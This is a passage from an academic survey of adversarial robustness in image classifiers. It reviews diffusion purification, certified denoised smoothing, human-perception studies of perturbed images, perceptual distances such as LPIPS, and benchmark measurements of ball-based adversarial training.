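| DISCO (no diffusion model) | Lee and Kim | 47.2% | 0.0% |

All these figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In the smaller ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 79.5% under Lee and Kim's strongest attack, so the defence has some value. But that figure also comes from an attack, and a stronger attack could lower it too.

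### How much of the robustness is randomness

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separate two reasons why an attack on a purification defence might fail. The purifier may weaken the adversarial change, or its random noise may make an effective one hard to find. To tell the two apart, they used the same noise in the purifier during the attack and the test. Robust accuracy dropped from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They also cite a separate group that used the same idea and found 16.8% on CIFAR-10.

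Researchers disagree about which figure to use. The fixed-noise figure is probably too pessimistic for a real adversary, who usually can't know the noise in advance and has the harder task of finding one change that works for most draws of it. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many draws, but this does not find the best change either. The directions it found had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of the fixed-noise attack. Averaging lowered robust accuracy to 59.3% in Yuezhang and Wei's tests, which is best read as an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

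Newer evaluations have had the same problems. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion purifier and measured 69% accuracy, higher than without any attack, and took this as a sign that the attack had no useful gradient. A better attack reduced accuracy to 28.1% on average and 14.1% by a worst-case measure. *TARO* (2026) re-examines CLIPure, which purifies an image by optimising it at test time. The original evaluation ignored how the optimisation responds to a change in the input, so it greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

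### What purification does to a perturbation

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals. The attack moved images an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08, and after purification they were 3.64 from the originals. A measure of visual similarity also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purification rarely restores the clean input, and that diffusion purifiers alter even unattacked images.

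These distances also show that the factor-of-two theorem can't apply here. If the original image is on the manifold, exact projection gives an image at most twice as far from the original as the attacked image was, which here means a distance of at most 2.16. The purified images were 3.4 times as far from the original as the attacked images were. The ratio was about 2.6 or 2.7 with the two other versions of the denoising process that Yuezhang and Wei tried.

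Purification does compress the differences between nearby images. With the noise held fixed, it shrank a small neighbourhood of images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, although it also moved the centre. An adversarial change of length 1.08 would then have a length of about 0.25 after purification, which is often still enough to fool an ordinary classifier. Stronger compression went with higher robust accuracy. Fixed-noise robust accuracy was 0.1% when a change kept 55% of its length and 35.3% when it kept 20%. Yuezhang and Wei predicted robust accuracy fairly well from the amount of compression and the size of the changes that fool the unprotected classifier. For three versions of the process, they predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

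More noise gives more compression but also erases more of the image. Lee and Kim found that accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily as noise increased.

The compression is uneven, and a simple model shows why. Suppose that the data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σᵢ² in direction i, and that each step moves an image towards higher probability with step size h. A change in direction i is then multiplied by

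1 − h/σᵢ²

at each step. Take a variance of 1 along the manifold, a variance of 0.01 away from it, and h = 0.005. An off-manifold change is halved at every step and after ten steps has 0.1% of its length left, while an on-manifold change keeps 95%. Yuezhang and Wei measured a similar pattern in real diffusion models. Like exact projection, purification can therefore do little about errors that lie on the manifold.

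In a real diffusion model, denoising also turns part of an off-manifold change into an on-manifold one, which an adversary can exploit. The purifier and the classifier together form one function of the input, and the adversary needs only a point in the ball where that function gives the wrong label. The model of the data restricts the purifier's output but not its input, so this point can be as unnatural as the ball allows. The adversary may choose it so that the purifier turns it into a natural picture that the classifier gets wrong.

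Measurements of realism support this account. Purification made the attacked images, as a group, statistically more similar to clean ones, but greater similarity was not consistently associated with higher robust accuracy across purifiers and noise levels.

### Denoised smoothing

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) use the same components as DiffPure but obtain a proof of robustness. They build on denoised smoothing (Salman and colleagues, 2020). Randomized smoothing needs a classifier that works on very noisy images, and Cohen and colleagues had to train one specially. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The system adds Gaussian noise to the input, removes it with the denoiser and classifies the result, then takes a majority vote over many repetitions. Carlini and colleagues use a diffusion model as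 the denoiser because diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise.

The certificate follows from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, with the denoiser and classifier together serving as f. Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, the certificate holds even if the diffusion model represents the manifold inaccurately. A poor denoiser leads to more wrong votes, which lowers p and shrinks the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, for example, a system that labels 99% of noisy copies correctly has a certified radius of 1.16. If a worse denoiser reduces that share to 60%, the radius falls to 0.13.

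An adversary gains nothing by choosing an input inside the certified ball that the diffusion model handles badly, because the proof already allows for the worst function f consistent with the votes around the original image. The proof also needs no gradient, so it avoids the difficulties that made evaluations of DiffPure misleading. Sampling still takes compute, though, and each vote now includes a pass through the diffusion model.

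The guarantee is still for an ℓ2 ball, however good the diffusion model is. If fog moves a photograph an ℓ2 distance of 10, a certificate of radius 1.16 does not cover the foggy version, even if the diffusion model was trained on thousands of foggy photographs.

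## Studies of how people judge perturbed inputs

A certificate can prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a perturbation set, but not that the answer should stay the same. The ball and the manifold are both proxies for the set of changes that should not alter the answer, and for pictures, people are usually the judges of which changes those are. Researchers have asked people whether they can see a change, what the altered picture shows, and whether it looks real. These judgments can differ, since someone may notice an odd tint on a photograph of a lizard and still call it a lizard.

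### Whether pixel norms match what people see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people in the United States to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw attacks meant to go unnoticed, made against Mądry and colleagues' networks, and a third saw changes of similar size designed to mislead people as well as the network. A team member made the misleading MNIST digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm made both kinds of attack. They differed mainly in whether the target was high or low structural similarity to the original, a standard measure that compares brightness, contrast and local structure.

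| Data and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to escape notice | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the share of answers that matched the original label, for 75 digits and for 100 photographs per norm. At the same ℓ2 distance of 6, people could name the object in nearly all of one set of pictures but in little more than half of the other, so distance alone doesn't determine whether a picture keeps its label. The ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, and the ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, so the study doesn't show that balls of the usual size contain pictures people would relabel.

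Sharif and colleagues also show that an image can move far in ℓ2 distance while people still recognize what it depicts. In their examples, slightly rotating and shifting a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog or a horse leaves the animal obvious but moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.8. A ball large enough to include the rotated horse therefore also includes changes of length 6 that mislead people.

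Asking whether people can see a change is a stricter test than asking whether they still recognise the object. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat in ten ways each. Participants strengthened each change one step at a time until the picture looked just noticeably different. Of 68 people enrolled, 42 passed the attention checks. If a norm measured visibility, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at about the same distance from the original in that norm.

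For the macaw picture, the median ℓ2 distance at which viewers began to notice a change was 4.1 in the direction of a projected gradient attack and 17.3 when every pixel value moved towards mid-grey (with values scaled from 0 to 1). The ImageNet reference radius of 3.0 comes to about 4.0 when adjusted for the larger pictures in this study. A typical viewer therefore began to notice the adversarial change at roughly the standard radius, but noticed the loss of contrast only at about four times that distance.

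A further comparison rules out every pixel norm at once. If s pixel values each change by a, the p-norm of the change is

a · s^(1/p),

which doesn't depend on where the values are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. When the values were scattered at random, people noticed at a median of 62 brightness steps, but when they were around the eyes, 37 steps were enough. No choice of p can account for that. With the panda, people even noticed a smaller change sooner. A 101×101 square in the middle became visible at 6 steps, while changing the whole picture took 9.5, probably because the square's edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

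Of the measures tested, the 3-norm fitted participants' judgments best, though still poorly. Structural similarity also failed, as did earth mover's distance, which treats each image as a histogram and measures how much brightness has to move to turn one into the other. The study used a small sample of three photographs, and participants could look back at the original, which people who see an altered image in practice usually can't do.

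### Small changes that alter what people see

A ball that is too small leaves out harmless changes, while one that is too large includes changes that alter the label people would give. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, where a change within the allowed norm leads people to relabel the image but the classifier keeps its old answer. One example is the digit that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's network called a 0 but most people would probably read as an 8.

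The argument that these errors are unavoidable starts from ε*(x), the distance from x to the nearest image that people would put in another class. A classifier that is robust on a ball around x with radius larger than ε*(x) must misclassify that image, while one that is robust only on a smaller ball may still fail on harmless changes that extend beyond it. A radius can avoid both problems only if every harmless change is shorter than every change that alters the label.

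This condition fails for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same length is invisible. If a classifier labels the original picture correctly and its prediction stays the same under every change of length 19, it labels the pineapple a goldfinch. The same can happen whenever the object is small, because covering it takes only a small ℓ2 change.

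The main experiment used MNIST, the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large balls. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the allowed norm. One of the researchers also edited 50 random digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image chose the same new digit.

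| Largest allowed change per pixel (ℓ∞) | Label changed, by program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another version of the program, limited by the number of pixels it changed, succeeded on 55 of 100 digits and needed to change an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. People agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared networks with people on the images whose label had changed. At a radius of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Another network was certified robust on 87% of test digits at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at that radius, this network gave the original answer 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited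 digits, about the rate expected from guessing.

The proof behind that certificate is correct. If the hand-edited digits are typical, 88% of test digits have an image within 0.4 that people would label differently. The network is certified to keep the same label within that distance for 87% of test digits. At least 75% of test digits then have both the certificate and such an image (0.87 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.75), and the network must mislabel that image.

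A radius of 0.4 is extreme for MNIST, since a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. But networks trained at radii below 0.1 also agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on altered images well outside their training balls. This suggests that the insensitivity a network learns inside a ball extends beyond it, although the network usually loses its robust accuracy soon after the ball ends.

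Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial dataset to explain how such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits. The first coordinate of each input is always +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. A second coordinate is +1 or −1 and has almost no connection with the label in general, but it nearly always agrees with the label in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. A classifier that reads only the second coordinate is accurate on the test data and withstands changes of up to 0.99 per coordinate. A change of just over 0.5 to the first coordinate reverses the true label, yet the classifier's prediction stays the same. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may act like the second coordinate, since it is a fairly good sign of an 8 in the dataset but presumably a poor one in handwriting generally.

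Randomly shifting and rotating the training digits removed some of these shortcuts and brought the networks' labels closer to people's. Networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

### Attacked photographs at a standard radius

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for the same problem on CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 test images, leaving it with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned each of these attacked images to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later labelled the unattacked versions too.

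An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and some of these images clearly show an animal of the wrong class. The other invalid images were too ambiguous to identify.

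If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for networks from how robust accuracy grows with computing power and data. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Part of the apparent gap between networks and perfect robustness therefore comes from the test.

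The exact figures deserve some caution. The three raters came from the team that ran the study, so they don't represent the public. The reported drop in accuracy suggests that they also misread more than a tenth of the unattacked versions, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to change the label that people give might find relabelled images in many more of the balls.

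The network's robustness probably contributed as well. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network ignores most meaningless noise, so an attack has to rely on changes that resemble real features. As defences improve, tests that use a ball of fixed radius could therefore become less valid.

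These findings do not apply directly to the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. None of the studies checked labels at that radius, and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 extends more than three times as far in ℓ2 distance.

### Whether generated images keep their label and look real

Images made by a generator need to be checked for both label and realism. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a GAN that takes a class label and a latent code, and searched for codes whose images a classifier got wrong. Because there was no original image to stay close to, the perturbation set resembles the class manifold. Five online workers labelled each image or marked it as not belonging to any class, and the majority answer was used. On real MNIST digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

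*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used StyleGAN, the generator behind OM-ImageNet, to make 4,800 adversarial pictures of scenes and objects. It reports the majority vote of three workers for each image.

| Source | Images | Majority vote differs from intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | MNIST, against two certified networks | 13.4% and 11.2% |
| Song and colleagues | MNIST, against an adversarially trained network | 14.8% |
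| Song and colleagues | SVHN, against an adversarially trained network | 15.8% |
| Song and colleagues | CelebA, against an adversarially trained network | 8.9% |
| *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* | scenes and objects | 0.8% |

Some cases fell well below the averages. In the attacks on the two certified networks, people accepted only 48% and 57% of the images meant to show the digit 1. This is probably partly because the search favours the generator's mistakes. If a code for "1" produces a 7, a good classifier will label it "7", and the search will count this as a successful attack. The generator's mistakes therefore make up a larger share of the apparent errors of better classifiers. Without human labels, all of these images would have been counted as classifier errors.

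Even so, most of the errors were real. The stronger certificate limits the error rate to 5.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but people could read 88.8% of the generated images that fooled that network as the intended digits. As Song and colleagues point out, this doesn't violate the certificates, which don't cover such images.

The generated digits looked more real than heavily perturbed ones, but not fully real. Shown one real and one adversarial image, people picked out the adversarial one 76.8% of the time when it came from the generator, and 92.9% of the time when it came from a pixel attack strong enough to fool the same certified network about as often. Guessing would give 50%. With StyleGAN, the attack itself made the images look only slightly less real. People took 74.7% of unaltered generated images for real, and 70.8% to 74.3% of the adversarial ones, depending on the type of attack.

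*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, three that use diffusion models and three that change colours. After tests of colour vision and comprehension, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). They didn't see an altered photograph beside its original. An attack would pass if a statistical test showed that its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs.

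None of the six attacks passed. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example also requires people to give the altered image its original label, but the rating task didn't ask what the images showed, so how often diffusion-based changes alter the label is still unknown. An image that looks edited can still be a fair test of a classifier if everybody recognises the object. But these images are poor evidence about errors on the data manifold, because people could, on average, tell them from the photographs the manifold is supposed to describe.

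### Perceptual distance as a middle course

If pixel distance is the weak point of the ball, one remedy is to keep the ball and change the distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, does this with LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of an image network. Both images pass through a trained network. At several layers, the method takes the list of feature values at each position in the image and rescales it to length 1, so that layers with large values don't dominate. It then combines the differences between the two images across positions and layers. If φ(x) stands for all the rescaled features of x, with each layer weighted for its size, the perturbation set is

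S(x) = { x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε }.

S(x) uses a perceptual cost and does not limit where altered inputs may lie, a combination missing from the earlier table of perturbation sets. However, it lacks the ball's simple geometry. There is no one-line formula for projecting onto S(x), and the set depends on which network supplies the features.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* concludes that this set closely approximates the one researchers would like to use, which contains every change that fools a model but that people can't perceive. It also reports that adversarial training on this set produces defences that work against kinds of attack not used in training. That would be a considerable advantage over pixel balls, since training on one norm often gives little protection against other kinds of change.

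One objection is that φ is itself a neural network, so small changes to its input can fool it. The distance may be large for a change that nobody can see, so that S(x) leaves out a dangerous input, or small for a change that everybody can see, so that training on S(x) makes a network ignore real differences.

Sen and colleagues tested a simpler feature distance than LPIPS, taken from the last hidden layer of the image network Inception V3, and found that it was too large for adversarial changes. On the macaw photograph, the just-noticeable change had a median feature distance of 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a projected gradient attack. A perturbation set with its radius based on the dots would exclude adversarial changes far smaller than those people can notice. This was a hard test for the distance, because the attack had targeted the same network that supplied the features. LPIPS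 also uses earlier layers, which may respond less strongly to such changes.

Tramèr and colleagues prove more generally that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the whole classification task. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, anyone could classify perfectly by keeping one labelled example per class and giving each image the label of the nearest example. A ready-made measure is therefore unlikely to be aligned.

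But to define a useful perturbation set, a distance only has to separate the changes people overlook from the ones they notice, near a given photograph. It might do that without solving the classification task, since it doesn't have to place every panda closer to every other panda than to any gibbon. A distance used for training also doesn't have to be right everywhere, because researchers can test the trained network with shifts, colour changes and pixel attacks that don't use LPIPS, and errors in the distance can't inflate those results. The reported generalisation to unseen attacks comes from tests of this kind.

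This reply works less well when LPIPS defines the test. Any mistake in φ carries over to a robust accuracy or certificate on S(x), just as a decoder's mistakes carry over to a latent certificate. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) draw only a limited conclusion from LPIPS in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. They limited the sum of all pixel changes and also capped the change to any single value. On ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate of one attack only from 89% to 85%, and the selected caps also gave lower LPIPS distances. They describe the lower distances as lower measured distortion and say this doesn't show that people can't see the change.

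## Measurements of what training on balls achieves outside them

Adversarial training on Euclidean balls uses altered images that nearly all lie off the data manifold. Robustness within a ball implies nothing about changes larger than its radius, such as those caused by snow or a warped lens, so only measurement can show whether the training helps with them.

### Ball benchmarks in 2026

Progress inside the balls has been large. On RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.0%, and the leading network, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, has 73.7%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on four RobustBench rankings, including this one, with ordinary networks. The first two columns of figures below describe the leading model for each ball. The last gives the average accuracy,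 in percentage points, that robust models lose on unaltered images relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Data and ball | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 |

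The ℓ2 figure of 87.3% is probably somewhat high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone and the model uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the features of an already trained network. Stronger attacks lowered the scores of two MeanSparse models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking from 75.3% to 73.1% and from 72.1% to 68.9%. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, another MeanSparse model's score fell from 44.8% to 42.3%. The leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, so the same caution applies to its 62.1%. AutoAttack also seems weaker in ℓ2 than in the other norms. Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and their combination matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole range of ℓ2 radii on 12 of 13 held-out models.

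Unaltered test photographs are on the data manifold, so the last column measures accuracy lost on inputs that do occur. About half of the comparisons use an ordinary network with a design related to the robust model's, because nobody has published the accuracy of one with the same design. With exact matches only, the average loss in accuracy is 4.0 points for the ℓ2 ball and 7.9 for the ℓ∞ ball on CIFAR-10, and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The true loss in accuracy could be higher, because many of the robust models were trained on extra or synthetic images that were not used to train the ordinary networks.

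The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, according to Bunzel. The rankings may therefore lag behind what is now possible.

### Random noise, blur and weather

RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy on common corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. A program applies these corruptions without searching for the worst case. Several networks on this list were trained only on balls, and two papers each describe training the same large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on both kinds of ball.

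| Training | Extra data | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (a smaller network) | no | 94.8% | 73.5% | 21.3 |
| ℓ∞ ball, 8/255 | no | 85.3% | 76.4% | 8.9 |
| ℓ2 ball, 0.5 | no | 90.9% | 84.9% | 6.0 |
| ℓ∞ ball, 8/255 | yes | 92.2% | 82.8% | 9.4 |
| ℓ2 ball, 0.5 | yes | 95.7% | 88.2% | 7.5 |
| AugMix (a different network) | no | 95.8% | 89.1% | 6.7 |
| NoisyMix (a different network) | no | 96.7% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

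In these measurements, training on balls improves accuracy on corrupted images. Without extra data, the ℓ2-trained network is almost 4 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images and more than 11 points more accurate on corrupted ones. The ℓ∞-trained network gains much less, mainly because its accuracy on clean images is lower. It trails the ℓ2-trained network by 5.6 points on clean images and 8.5 points on corrupted ones. The ℓ∞ ball also extends much farther in ℓ2 distance than the ℓ2 ball, so the difference between the two networks partly reflects ball size.

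Methods that take less computation than adversarial training do as well or better. AugMix trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, and NoisyMix adds random noise to a similar method; neither searches for worst-case perturbations. Even a small ResNet trained with plain Gaussian noise added to half of each batch reached 85.0% accuracy, slightly more than the much larger network reached with ℓ2 adversarial training. This comparison favors noise training, because Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in the test.

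The two approaches can also work better together than alone. For the same small ResNet, a version of AugMix scored 86.6%, a less compute-intensive form of perceptual adversarial training scored 84.1%, and the two combined scored 88.5%.

### Worst-case changes of colour, weather and shape

Random snow is easier to withstand than snow placed by an adversary. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wrote programs that make adjustable changes to an ImageNet photograph, and let a gradient attack choose the settings. Each program A takes the photograph x and a list of settings δ, which gives the perturbation set

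S(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

This is a latent ball with a hand-written program in place of a learned decoder. The defender must not have trained on any of the changes used in the test. A study with human participants checked that the altered photographs kept their meaning at the strength used for scoring.

The table gives the accuracy of four networks under each of the eight main attacks. Three are ResNet-50s. The fourth, DINOv2, is much larger and was trained on unlabeled images, without adversarial training.

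| Worst-case change | Ordinary | ℓ∞-trained (8/255) | ℓ2-trained (radius 5) | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression errors | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| Snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Coarser pixels | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Warped shapes | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 42.6% |
| Colours shifted in bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
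| Wood-grain rings | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Striped texture | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 29.9% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 27.7% |
| No attack | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 86.1% |

Both kinds of ball training raise the average over the eight attacks, but it stays low, and accuracy on unaltered photographs falls by about 20 points. They help with snow and shifted colours but hardly at all with polygons or striped texture. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline because of its higher average. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%. JPEG stores each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns, so errors in the stored numbers spread over the whole block and look much like faint pixel noise. The JPEG attack is therefore probably the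 most similar of the eight to an attack inside an ℓ2 ball.

Some networks with no ball robustness do better than either. ConvNeXt-V2-large, trained on a larger collection of photographs, scores 0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 but averages 19.2% on the unforeseen changes. Its accuracy is 39.1% under warping, 4.0% under snow and 0% under JPEG errors. A vision transformer (another network design) trained on ℓ∞ balls of radius 4/255 scores 26.3%, 27.1% and 52.6% on the same three changes and averages 25.8% overall, close to DINOv2's average. Ball training and better general training therefore seem to help against different changes, although these networks differ in too many ways to measure the effect of each.

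Training the same ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training photograph into another, raised its accuracy under warping to 17.9%, higher than with either kind of ball training. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs rose to 78.6%.

Training on a larger ball does not reliably help. An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), used 100 ImageNet classes and a different score, which is a network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training directly on that attack. The "unforeseen" column averages the scores for six attacks, including fog, snow and warping.

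| ℓ∞ training radius | No attack | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on small balls brings most of the benefit with few drawbacks. As the radius grows from 8/255 to 16/255, robustness inside the ball still improves, but robustness to perturbations outside it declines. With ℓ2 training, the unforeseen score peaked later and higher, at 50.7. Kang and colleagues also warn that results depend on the strength of the test. One ℓ2-trained network appeared well defended against slight warping but failed against stronger warping.

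All of these attacks leave the data manifold, because natural photographs don't show cats behind optimised polygons. They test large changes that preserve the label, which the ball also omits. The clearest evidence on changes along a manifold is still Lin and colleagues' OM-ImageNet, where training on pixel balls helped only slightly against latent attacks.

### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

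*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) suggests why training on balls achieves so little outside them. The gradient of a class score with respect to the input can be displayed as an image showing the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. For ordinary networks this image looks like static, while for robust networks it often outlines the object. The paper attributes the difference to robustness off the manifold.

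Let ∇f be the gradient of a class score f at a real image, and let P project a vector onto the directions that stay on the manifold there. The off-manifold share of the gradient is

ρ = ‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖².

Srinivas and colleagues prove that ρ also equals the share of the network's average squared response to tiny Gaussian noise that comes from the noise's off-manifold part. A small change u alters the score by about ∇f · u. If each coordinate of u has variance σ², the average squared response is σ²‖∇f‖², and the off-manifold part of u alone produces σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖². Dividing the second by the first gives ρ. If a network does not respond to off-manifold noise, its gradient must lie along the manifold. A short step along such a gradient leads from one real image towards another, so the gradient tends to show parts of objects.

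Ball training treats all directions alike, but its effects differ between them. A method related to adversarial training adds a penalty λ‖∇f‖² to the ordinary loss. This penalty splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part raises the ordinary loss because it makes real images of different classes harder to tell apart, whereas reducing the off-manifold part doesn't affect the loss on real data, so training can shrink it first. For the same reason, ball training can remove the leftover weights that cause adversarial examples according to the codimension theory.

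To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, random noise or ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder supplied an estimate of the manifold's directions. They then measured how much the output moved under random changes of equal size on and off the manifold, and found three regimes:

- With weak robust training, networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.
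- With moderate training, the off-manifold response falls below the on-manifold response, which stays about constant. Accuracy remains good.
- With excessive training, the on-manifold response falls too, and accuracy drops steeply with it.

Gradients were most meaningful in the middle regime, as measured by their LPIPS similarity to the directions in which a diffusion model would move an image to make it more probable. On ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, excessive training again lowered both accuracy and this similarity.

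In the middle regime, then, ball training changes the network's behaviour off the manifold but barely changes it on the manifold, which fits the small gain on OM-ImageNet. The third regime resembles the invariance-based errors that Tramèr and colleagues found, because a network that barely responds to on-manifold changes will miss some that alter the true label. "On-manifold robustness" in this paper means a small response to any on-manifold change, including changes that should alter the network's answer, so more of it is not always better.

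The measurements use random changes, which understate the model's sensitivity off the manifold relative to its sensitivity on it. The response to a random unit vector in n dimensions is only about 1/√n times the length of the gradient in those dimensions. If the manifold had 20 dimensions out of 3,072, equal responses to the two kinds of noise would mean that the off-manifold gradient was √(3,052/20), or about 12, times as long as the on-manifold one. An attack that follows the gradient would still leave the manifold almost at a right angle. The measured crossover therefore comes well before ρ is small.

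Srinivas and colleagues prove that if a photograph's background is independent of its class, the gradient of the best possible classifier has no component in the background, even though changes to the background stay on the data manifold. They also added a letter A to MNIST digits as an irrelevant object. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for a robust network. So ball training can also teach a network to ignore some on-manifold changes, provided they carry no information about the label.

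### The images a network accepts with confidence

Another way to look outside the ball is to ask which images a network would put in a class, starting from anywhere in pixel space. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study the set of all images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9 for a class c:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

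They call this the network's perceptual manifold. It is a property of the network and differs from the data manifold. To sample it, they start with an image of uniform random noise, change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of c, and stop once that probability passes 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

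(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

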